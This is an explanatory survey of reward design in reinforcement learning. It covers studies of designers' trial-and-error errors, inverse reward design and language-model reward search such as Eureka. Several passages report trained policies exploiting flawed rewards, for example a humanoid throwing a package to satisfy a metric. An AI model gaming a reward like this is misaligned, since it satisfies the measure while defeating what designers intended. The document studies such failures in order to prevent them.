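1. Write a candidate reward function and the rest of the task definition.
2. Pick a learning algorithm.
3. Train a policy.
4. Watch what the policy does. If it isn't right, change the reward function and repeat.

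Nearly everyone revises rewards by trial and error, a loop that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mentions is jokingly called "graduate student descent". Among the driving papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed, all eight whose authors described their process used some form of trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

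Trial and error catches blatant mistakes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They object that the designer changes the problem definition to suit one attempted solution. The final reward may then suit only the conditions of the trials. For example, a designer may judge each version after an hour of training, then train the last one for a week without having seen what any version produces after that long.

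### Rankings that change with the training settings

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward function that works well with one way of training also works with another. They used Hungry Thirsty, a version of Singh and colleagues' world with food and water. As in the original, the task metric is the number of steps without hunger, and a thirsty agent cannot eat. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks, and walls block some moves. The agent is hungry unless it ate in the previous step. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

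The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers [a, b, c, d] define it:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the task metric exactly.

The researchers tried 5,196 combinations of values between −1 and 1, leaving out some that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward function and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. They then changed a training setting, ranked the functions again and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, the statistic behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

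| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Even at 0.12, the two settings agree on which of two reward functions is better only 56% of the time, ignoring ties. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] was an extreme case. Over 1,000 further runs, agents trained with it averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 6 with 0.99.

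Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 reward functions that people wrote in their user study, and tau for each pair of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function led to an average of about 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, and about 3 with A2C, another standard algorithm.

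The discount-factor results are partly to be expected, because changing the discount factor can change which policies are best. This doesn't explain the learning-rate result. Chance may also have lowered the correlations, since reward functions with nearly equal scores can easily change order when each average comes from ten runs. But chance doesn't explain the extreme cases, which held up when the researchers repeated them many more times.

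Such reversals also happen outside small grids, as when Roach's reward beat CaRL's at one mini-batch size and lost badly at a larger one.

Revising a reward by trial and error also makes it harder to compare algorithms fairly. If a researcher tunes a reward for an algorithm and then removes one component of the algorithm, performance may fall just because the reward no longer suits the modified algorithm.

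### What 30 designers wrote

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, work on Hungry Thirsty for an hour. Each chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants used a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

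The researchers called a reward function valid for a layout if its best policy achieved as many steps without hunger as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. They computed these policies directly, so the test did not depend on how well an agent had learned. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when food and water were as far apart as possible.

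One participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], shows how the layout can matter. Suppose the agent walks from the water to the food, eats for 10 steps (the average time before thirst returns), and walks back thirsty. The table compares this trip with spending the same number of steps drinking.

| Distance in steps | Return from the trip | Return from drinking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 + 10 − 0.15 = 11.35 | 16 × 0.5 = 8 |
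| 9 | 4.5 + 10 − 0.45 = 14.05 | 28 × 0.5 = 14 |

At 9 steps the two are almost equal, but on 61% of trips the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back. So on average it does better by staying at the water. The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry and not thirsty was "not the way to go".

All but one of the participants (97%) used a shaped reward, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average and often continued editing after finding a valid one. To see whether the editing helped, the researchers trained three algorithms, with standard settings, on every reward function each participant had tried. Of the 22 people who had tried more than one reward function and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had made an earlier attempt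 that clearly beat their submission with at least one algorithm. One of them had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2.

The test shows that 15 people's final rewards were less widely useful than ones they had already tried. These people may still have chosen well for their own algorithm and settings, which the researchers set aside.

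### Rating states instead of adding up reward

Most participants (83%) chose the four numbers by judging how good each state was. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best state, and −1 to being both, as the worst. This participant considered thirst worse than hunger, and so gave −0.35 to being only thirsty and 0.3 to being only hungry. These numbers rank the four states as the participant intended, but the best policy under them is to drink forever.

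The reason is that the agent maximises the sum of rewards over the episode. With food and water 9 steps apart, the same trip for food earns

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 3.7

while drinking for those 28 steps earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. The agent never reaches the state worth 1, because it can collect 0.3 at every step without going anywhere. The task metric gives the trip 10 and drinking 0.

Only 30% of participants commented on how rewards add up or how often the agent would visit each state. Booth and colleagues consider this neglect the main cause of the invalid rewards. Participants could have caught the mistake before training by adding up the rewards for two imagined trajectories.

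The study covers one small grid and a one-hour session, so the percentages may not apply to a team that works on a driving reward for months. The researchers could identify invalid rewards only because Hungry Thirsty has a known task metric, which a driving team lacks.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

The layouts a designer has in mind say something about how far to trust the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as its definition. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. For a written reward w and a true reward r,

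P(w | r) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in training of the policy that w produces)

The number β says how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The program then applies Bayes' rule to find how probable each true reward is:

P(r | w) ∝ P(w | r) × P(r)

Suppose a designer trains a robot in an environment with only dirt and grass. The dirt path takes 8 steps, and a shortcut takes 6 steps but crosses 3 cells of grass. Each step gives a reward of -1. The designer adds a penalty of 2 per grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt path. Without the penalty, it would take the shortcut.

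If each grass cell lowers the true return by 2, the dirt path has a true return of −8 and the shortcut −12. With β = 1, the designer writes the penalty with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. If grass is harmless, the shortcut has a true return of −6, and the probability is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that grass is harmful is now 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%.

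Now suppose the robot meets lava, which the designer never considered. The training environment had no lava, so the reward for lava does not affect the true return of either path there. The evidence therefore does not change the probabilities for lava. If each lava cell was equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 beforehand, the two values remain equally likely.

A robot that takes the written reward literally gives lava a value of 0. If each step earns −1, and a route across two lava cells takes 4 steps while a detour takes 10, the robot crosses the lava. It also crosses if it treats −10 and +10 as equally likely values for a lava cell and maximises the expected return, because the two values average to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The lava route could return −4 − 20 = −24, while the detour always returns −10, so the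 robot takes the detour.

They tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland, where training maps had no lava and test maps had 5% lava. In the simplest versions, the robot using the method could identify each terrain, and it avoided lava far more often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and learned its reward from 50 raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and the target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which hurt the literal robot's performance, while the other robot's inference became harder because the written reward was no longer a weighted sum of the sensor readings.

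The worst-case rule makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases. They also consider only true rewards that are weighted sums of features, and the calculation requires solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the program can do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards.

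Booth and colleagues' results partly support the assumption behind inverse reward design, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones. But five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layouts, and a program that assumed those designers had chosen well would infer the wrong objectives from their rewards. Designers who habitually rate states also repeat the same kind of mistake, whereas the 2017 inverse reward design model treats errors as random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors as future work.

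### Searching for environments where the reward misleads

A program can show the designer a map with lava and ask for a revised reward, instead of making the robot cautious about lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) builds this into the trial-and-error loop. After each revision, the program updates the probabilities of the possible true rewards. It then proposes the environment in which the designer's next reward should most reduce uncertainty about the true reward. In the example above, a map where the shortest route crosses lava could settle whether lava is good or bad, while another map of dirt and grass would provide no information about it.

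They tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, distance from other vehicles and position in the lane. With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to better rewards than environments chosen at random or the hardest ones, where cars and cones were closest. Some of the proposed environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

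He and Dragan also had 14 robotics experts from their university design rewards over four rounds. The resulting cars committed the fewest violations in new environments when the program had chosen the environments for those rounds by expected information. The violations included collisions, leaving the road and stopping.

He and Dragan say that a simpler method, searching for environments with many violations, is common in industry. But experts gave some of the worst ratings to trajectories with no violations, such as a car narrowly missing another. A search for violations would not have found these cases, even though they show the designer that the reward puts too little weight on distance from other cars.

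The method needs a simulator that can generate realistic environments, and a lot of planning. With 100 candidate rewards and 100 candidate environments, the program must solve 10,000 planning problems per round. That is feasible for a simple car with known dynamics, but not if each problem requires a full training run. He and Dragan leave open how to combine the method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

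### Correcting a written reward with comparisons

More recent methods keep the written reward and learn a correction from people's comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* writes the reward as

R(s, a, s′) = R_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. The program trains a policy on the current reward, then asks for comparisons between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. It fits g to the answers, trains a new policy and repeats.

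The training method discourages corrections to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the reward of the worse trajectory and leaving the better one unchanged. On the highway where the reward measures average speed, g should therefore lower the reward for blocking the slip road and change little else. This bias suits cases where the written reward is too high for some behaviour, and the method relaxes it over time in case the error is of another kind.

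The researchers tested the method on highway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a small grid. Within the number of comparisons they allowed, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. It also worked with a random reference policy. In every task except traffic, its advantage over each alternative was statistically significant at some stage. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. A simulation based on the true reward answered all the comparisons, and mistakes by real people could make the method less effective.

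*Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses the same sum of a written reward and a learned correction. In real manipulation tasks, robots reached high success rates faster with this approach than with the method it builds on. It also worked when the written reward was noisy or even had the opposite of the intended meaning. It did less well in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and grid experiments because it compared the policy's trajectories only with one another. If every car blocks the slip road in all of those trajectories, comparing them can't show that merging is better.

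A designer can also revise the weights without running a policy. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use language models to draft a small set of features and estimate the range of each feature's total over a trajectory. Their program then generates pairs of made-up totals to compare. For a car, the question might be whether a trip with more progress and more hard braking is better than one with less of both. Each pair differs in at most two features, and the program chooses the pairs whose ranking varies most among the reward functions that are still plausible.

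In highway driving, pandemic and insulin tasks, the learned rewards ranked trajectories more accurately than rewards that a language model wrote directly. The answers came from the true reward or another language model, so the study doesn't show how well people would answer. The format may suit people, though, because the questions are about totals, which leaves less room for rating states one at a time. Some of the invented trips may be impossible, and a feature the language models leave out still gets no weight.

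### A more disciplined loop

With these tools, the designer still has to decide which part of the design to change. Knox says there are no established best practices for reward design yet, but the studies above support some precautions.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for the shaping reward, because shaping is part of the solution. They accept revising the true reward only when watching a policy changes the designer's understanding of what the task requires.

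The test for loopholes, which compares a bad trip with a corrected one, helps the designer decide what to change. For example, a car may brake sharply at every junction and still earn a higher true return than on the corrected trip, because the true reward leaves out comfort. The designer has then learned that comfort matters to the task and should add it to the true reward.

| What the designer finds | What to change |
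|---|---|
| The true reward ranks the worse trip higher | the true reward |
| The true reward ranks the trips correctly, but the agent doesn't learn to drive well | the shaping or the training method |
| The shaping helps one algorithm and hinders another | the shaping |
| The true reward works in familiar layouts and fails in a new one | the true reward, followed by a test on other new layouts |

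The designer should set aside some layouts before starting and not look at them while adjusting the reward. Once a failure in one of them leads to a revision, that layout is no longer an independent test, so the designer needs another. Training a second algorithm takes a lot of compute for a driving system, but a designer could do it only for the final few candidate rewards.

The designer should log each version's true reward, shaping reward, discount factor, step length, rule for ending an episode, algorithm and results, and the reason for the change. The designer can then rerun old versions when the algorithm changes. With such a log, the participant who submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100] could have rerun the first attempt once with DDQN and found that it was better for that algorithm.

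## Letting language models write and revise reward code

A language model can take over much of the trial-and-error loop. It writes a reward function as a program, receives the results of training a policy on it, and uses them to write a better version. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form of this loop that most later work builds on. It used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

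### How the loop works

Eureka gives the language model a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes. From this code the model learns which variables it can use, such as joint angles or the position of an object. Each round then has four steps:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions.
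2. The program trains a policy on each one with PPO.
3. The program scores each policy with the task metric.
4. The language model receives the round's best reward function, together with the metric and the value of every reward term at regular points during training, and writes 16 revisions of it.

A search runs for five rounds. Some of the generated programs crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.

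Reporting each reward term's value separately helps because a low score alone doesn't show what went wrong. If a term's value barely changes during training, the policy isn't learning to improve it, so Ma and colleagues instruct the language model to rescale, rewrite or drop it. They also instruct the model to scale down any term that is much larger than the rest. When they gave the model only the task metric, the average score on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

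### One round of revision

In one task, two robot hands have to pass an object from one palm to the other. Let d be the object's distance from its target position and r the angle between its orientation and the target orientation. The benchmark's designers had written this reward:

exp(−10d − 0.2r)

During training, the average d fell from 0.41 to 0.21, while r stayed at about 2.2 radians. The success rate never rose above 33%. GPT-4 pointed out that r had barely changed and proposed making the reward more sensitive to rotation. The best revision of that round was:

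exp(−12.5d − 0.1r)

Success rose to 64%, but the new formula halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance, the opposite of what GPT-4 proposed. Bringing the object from a distance of 0.2 to 0.03 multiplies the old reward by 5.5 and the new one by 8.4. This may be why the revision worked, since the task metric ignores rotation and counts a success whenever the distance is below 0.03. The search keeps whatever scores well, even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

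### Comparison with expert-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka in 29 simulated environments with ten kinds of robot. They compared its rewards with those that reinforcement learning researchers had written for the benchmarks. They scored both using each benchmark's task metric, such as forward speed for a running robot or the success rate for opening a bottle. They trained five policies on each final reward and averaged the best metric value each reached.

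The headline result is that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks, but this figure includes ties. Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of the 20 in the other. The training settings favoured the experts, because the benchmarks' designers had tuned those settings for the original rewards. But Eureka's result for each task is the best of five searches, which took 400 training runs in total, probably far more than the experts used.

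A single search can easily fail. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks with a small, cheap language model. On all five, the average result was worse than with the simulator's default reward. Their own method had the same problem, and they conclude that a designer needs several searches to find a good reward.

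### Getting more from each training run

Eureka keeps only the latest reward and its results. If a round produces nothing as good as the round before, the next round starts from the worse reward. Later methods keep more history, but many still discard most of the information they gather. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li and colleagues examined a method that arranges rewards in a tree and chooses which branch to extend by score. Across seven tasks, 77% of its 684 candidates each took a full training run but neither improved on the best score so far nor appeared in a later prompt.

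Their alternative, ARBO, lets a language-model agent search a log of every candidate's code, score, training curves and error messages. The agent reads whatever it considers relevant, keeps notes on what it thinks went wrong, and writes the next batch. Only the evaluation program can write to the log, so the agent can't alter its own scores. The agent is told to start afresh after 20 rounds without improvement, since it might otherwise keep refining the same design.

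With 128 candidates per task, ARBO reached an average success rate of 91.8% on ten two-handed manipulation tasks, compared with 70.7% for five earlier methods. The best of the five was Eureka, at 79.2%, although Li and colleagues ran it with batches of 4 instead of 16. ARBO did barely better than the other methods at controlling traffic lights, a task that gives feedback on delays at every step. It also needs a capable language model, and one without reasoning training produced almost no improvement.

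*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer proposes unfamiliar kinds of reward term, the Guardian makes small changes to stabilise the best reward, and the Evolver combines two good rewards. The Explorer produces most of each round's 16 candidates at first, and the other two roles produce most of them later.

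R2E averaged 2.49 across six tasks, compared with 1.46 for Eureka. On this scale, a policy trained on the bare task metric scores 0 and one trained on the expert-written reward scores 1. Most of the gap comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the expert reward worked so badly that R2E scored about 8. Without that task, R2E averages 1.36 and Eureka 1.13.

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of full training runs by first screening candidate rewards for a robot that has to cross a crowd without hitting anyone. The first stage, which uses the least compute, ranks recorded trajectories by simple rules that put success above progress and progress above collision, then checks how closely each candidate reproduces this ranking. The check takes minutes on an ordinary processor and resembles the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, except that rules replace the expert.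 A reward can rank finished trajectories well and still give an untrained policy nothing to learn from, so the next stage trains small policies on the candidates. Full training comes last and runs for only a few rounds.

| Source of the reward | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% |

EvoNav's robot did worse than the robot with the hand-written reward on a secondary measure, the share of time spent intruding on people's space (7.7 versus 4.2). The screening rules rank only by success, progress and collisions, so the first stage did not select for less intrusion.

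### A real robot and a simulated car

Rewards written this way can work outside a simulator. *DrEureka* (2024) used a language model to write the reward for a four-legged robot and to choose how much to vary the simulated physics during training, so that the policy could work in the real world. On real terrain, the robot walked 34% faster and 20% farther than with a human-designed reward and physics settings. Because both changed together, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone. The same method taught the robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task for which no human-designed settings existed.

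*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of vision-language models to train driving policies. One model plans the next stage of training, others write the reward terms and set the traffic difficulty, and another reviews the results. In the CARLA simulator, the policies learned to overtake, merge and cross junctions without traffic lights. The researchers also ran tests on real hardware.

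Their task metric is the success rate. Suppose one car completes 95 merges out of 100 and crashes in the other 5, while a second completes 94 and waits until time runs out in the other 6. The success rate ranks the first car higher, though almost everyone would rather ride in the second. A search that uses this metric will select a reward that leads to the first car's behavior.

### Why the search needs a task metric

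All of these searches need the designer to supply a task metric. When one exists, as it does for lifting a cup, the searches can overcome sparse feedback. In Li and colleagues' ten tasks, training on the success signal alone succeeded 1.4% of the time.

These searches still need a defined objective, because no program can score the candidates without a metric. For driving, the designer could first write a true reward, with a collision penalty based on an acceptable accident rate, and use its return as the metric. The language model would then search only for shaping rewards.

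Even then, crashes are so rare that measuring the return would take a lot of simulated driving. Testing 128 candidates over 5 million km each would take 640 million km.

### Substitutes for a metric

Ma and colleagues tried replacing the automatic feedback with a person's comments on the robot's behaviour. Their humanoid first moved in squat jumps. After one comment it waddled like a duck with its torso low, and after another it hopped on one foot. The person also noticed that GPT-4 had dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and asked for it back. When 20 people compared videos, a large majority preferred the resulting robot to the faster one that Eureka had optimised for speed.

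The comments captured something that speed doesn't measure. But this search had only one candidate per round, and a person would have to watch 80 videos to judge every candidate in a normal search. The person would also miss rare failures. If a car crashes on one trip in 1,000, five videos have about a 0.5% chance of showing a crash.

Cardenoso and Caarls have a language model devise a measure of success from the task description and write it as code. They choose the best candidate reward by a vote among three such measures. The chosen rewards did about as well as Eureka's or better on metrics that the researchers had defined separately.

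Those tasks all had an obvious measure, such as forward speed or the angle of a pole. For "drive safely", a language model might propose the average distance to other vehicles, which is greatest for a car that stays parked away from traffic. Voting among three measures helps if one differs from the others, but not if all three share the same misunderstanding.

**Judgments by vision-language models.** In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) split an instruction into subtasks and have a vision-language model watch videos of each trained policy, score every subtask and describe what went wrong. In one task, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Eureka, which received only numerical feedback, found a reward that made the robot throw the package to the goal, and this was a success by the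 benchmark's metric.

The new method also went wrong at first. The robot leaned on the package with its torso, and the judge reported weak hand contact. The language model then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so the robot got no such reward unless both hands touched the package. Using the average would still have rewarded moving the package with one hand. The alignment score, which measures how well the behaviour matches the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

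Across four humanoid tasks, the method had a higher alignment score than Eureka (0.70 against 0.47) but a lower success rate (0.42 against 0.52). The alignment scores are weaker evidence than the success rates because they came from GPT-4.1, a vision-language model that may miss the same faults as GPT-5, the vision-language model that judged the videos during the search.

Vision-language judges make mistakes, as the robot arm that opened the wrong drawer showed. That arm trained directly on the judge's scores, whereas here the judge only chooses among a few dozen finished policies, so training probably has less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors. The instruction must still mention everything that matters. "Maintain contact" rules out throwing the package, but an instruction that only asked for delivery would have allowed it.

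### Cost and lucky winners

Training policies takes most of the time. On Li and colleagues' ten manipulation tasks, one candidate took an hour on average, so a search with 128 candidates needed about 128 hours of training per task, some of it in parallel. ARBO also reads 177,000 tokens (word fragments) per candidate, compared with 3,900 for Eureka. The researchers compare methods by number of candidates alone, which is reasonable when training is slow but favours ARBO when training is fast.

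A designer can avoid training if the language model writes the controller instead of the reward. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a model examines each failed attempt and rewrites the robot's control program before the next one. The final programs succeeded every time on two simulated manipulation tasks and 91% of the time on a third, cube stacking. The model identified the cause of the remaining cube-stacking failures but did not find a way to avoid them. Kumar expects reward search to reach higher performance where large-scale training is feasible.

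Trying many candidates also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 128 rewards all lead to 70% success on average, and luck in training gives the measured scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The best measured score will then be about 83%. ARBO's 91.8% is an average of such best scores, with one training run per candidate, so it is probably somewhat too high. The methods it beat had the same advantage. Training the winning reward several more times with new random seeds gives a fairer figure, as Ma and colleagues and Chang and colleagues did.

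Cardenoso and Caarls tested each final reward on the seed used during the search and on four new ones. For a flying robot and for opening a cabinet, their method's best results were considerably better on the original seed than on the new ones. This gap matters to a designer who wants to reuse the reward on a slightly different robot, but not to one who only wants the trained policy and can keep it. Booth and colleagues found that changing the algorithm or its settings can also change how rewards rank, and an automated search normally keeps both fixed.

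### Whether readable code makes errors easier to find

A reward written as code is easier to inspect than a neural network, because the designer can read it and apply most of Knox and colleagues' checks before training anything. It is also easy to correct, as the change to the package reward shows.

However, the explanation that comes with the code can be wrong. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a robot hand has to turn an object, and GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning it too fast. For a speed ω above 5, the penalty is

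exp(−10(ω − 5))

This penalty is close to 1 just above the limit, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and almost zero at 6, so faster spinning is penalized less. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and the automatic feedback would not have revealed the mistake.

The humanoid's reward contains another error, in a term that a code comment describes as a penalty for having both feet off the ground. According to the simulator's observation code, the two numbers this term checks are forces at joints, not contacts with the ground. The term also sums these numbers over all the simulated robots, so every robot gets the same penalty regardless of what its own feet are doing.

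Both errors are visible in a few lines of code, but only to someone who works out what the lines calculate. A designer can find many such errors by entering a few values, such as one slow and one fast spin, and checking that the worse behaviour gets the lower reward. These checks don't reveal behaviour that nobody has imagined. A designer who rewards a robot for moving a package closer to its goal may not think of the robot throwing it, so the designer also has to watch the trained robot.
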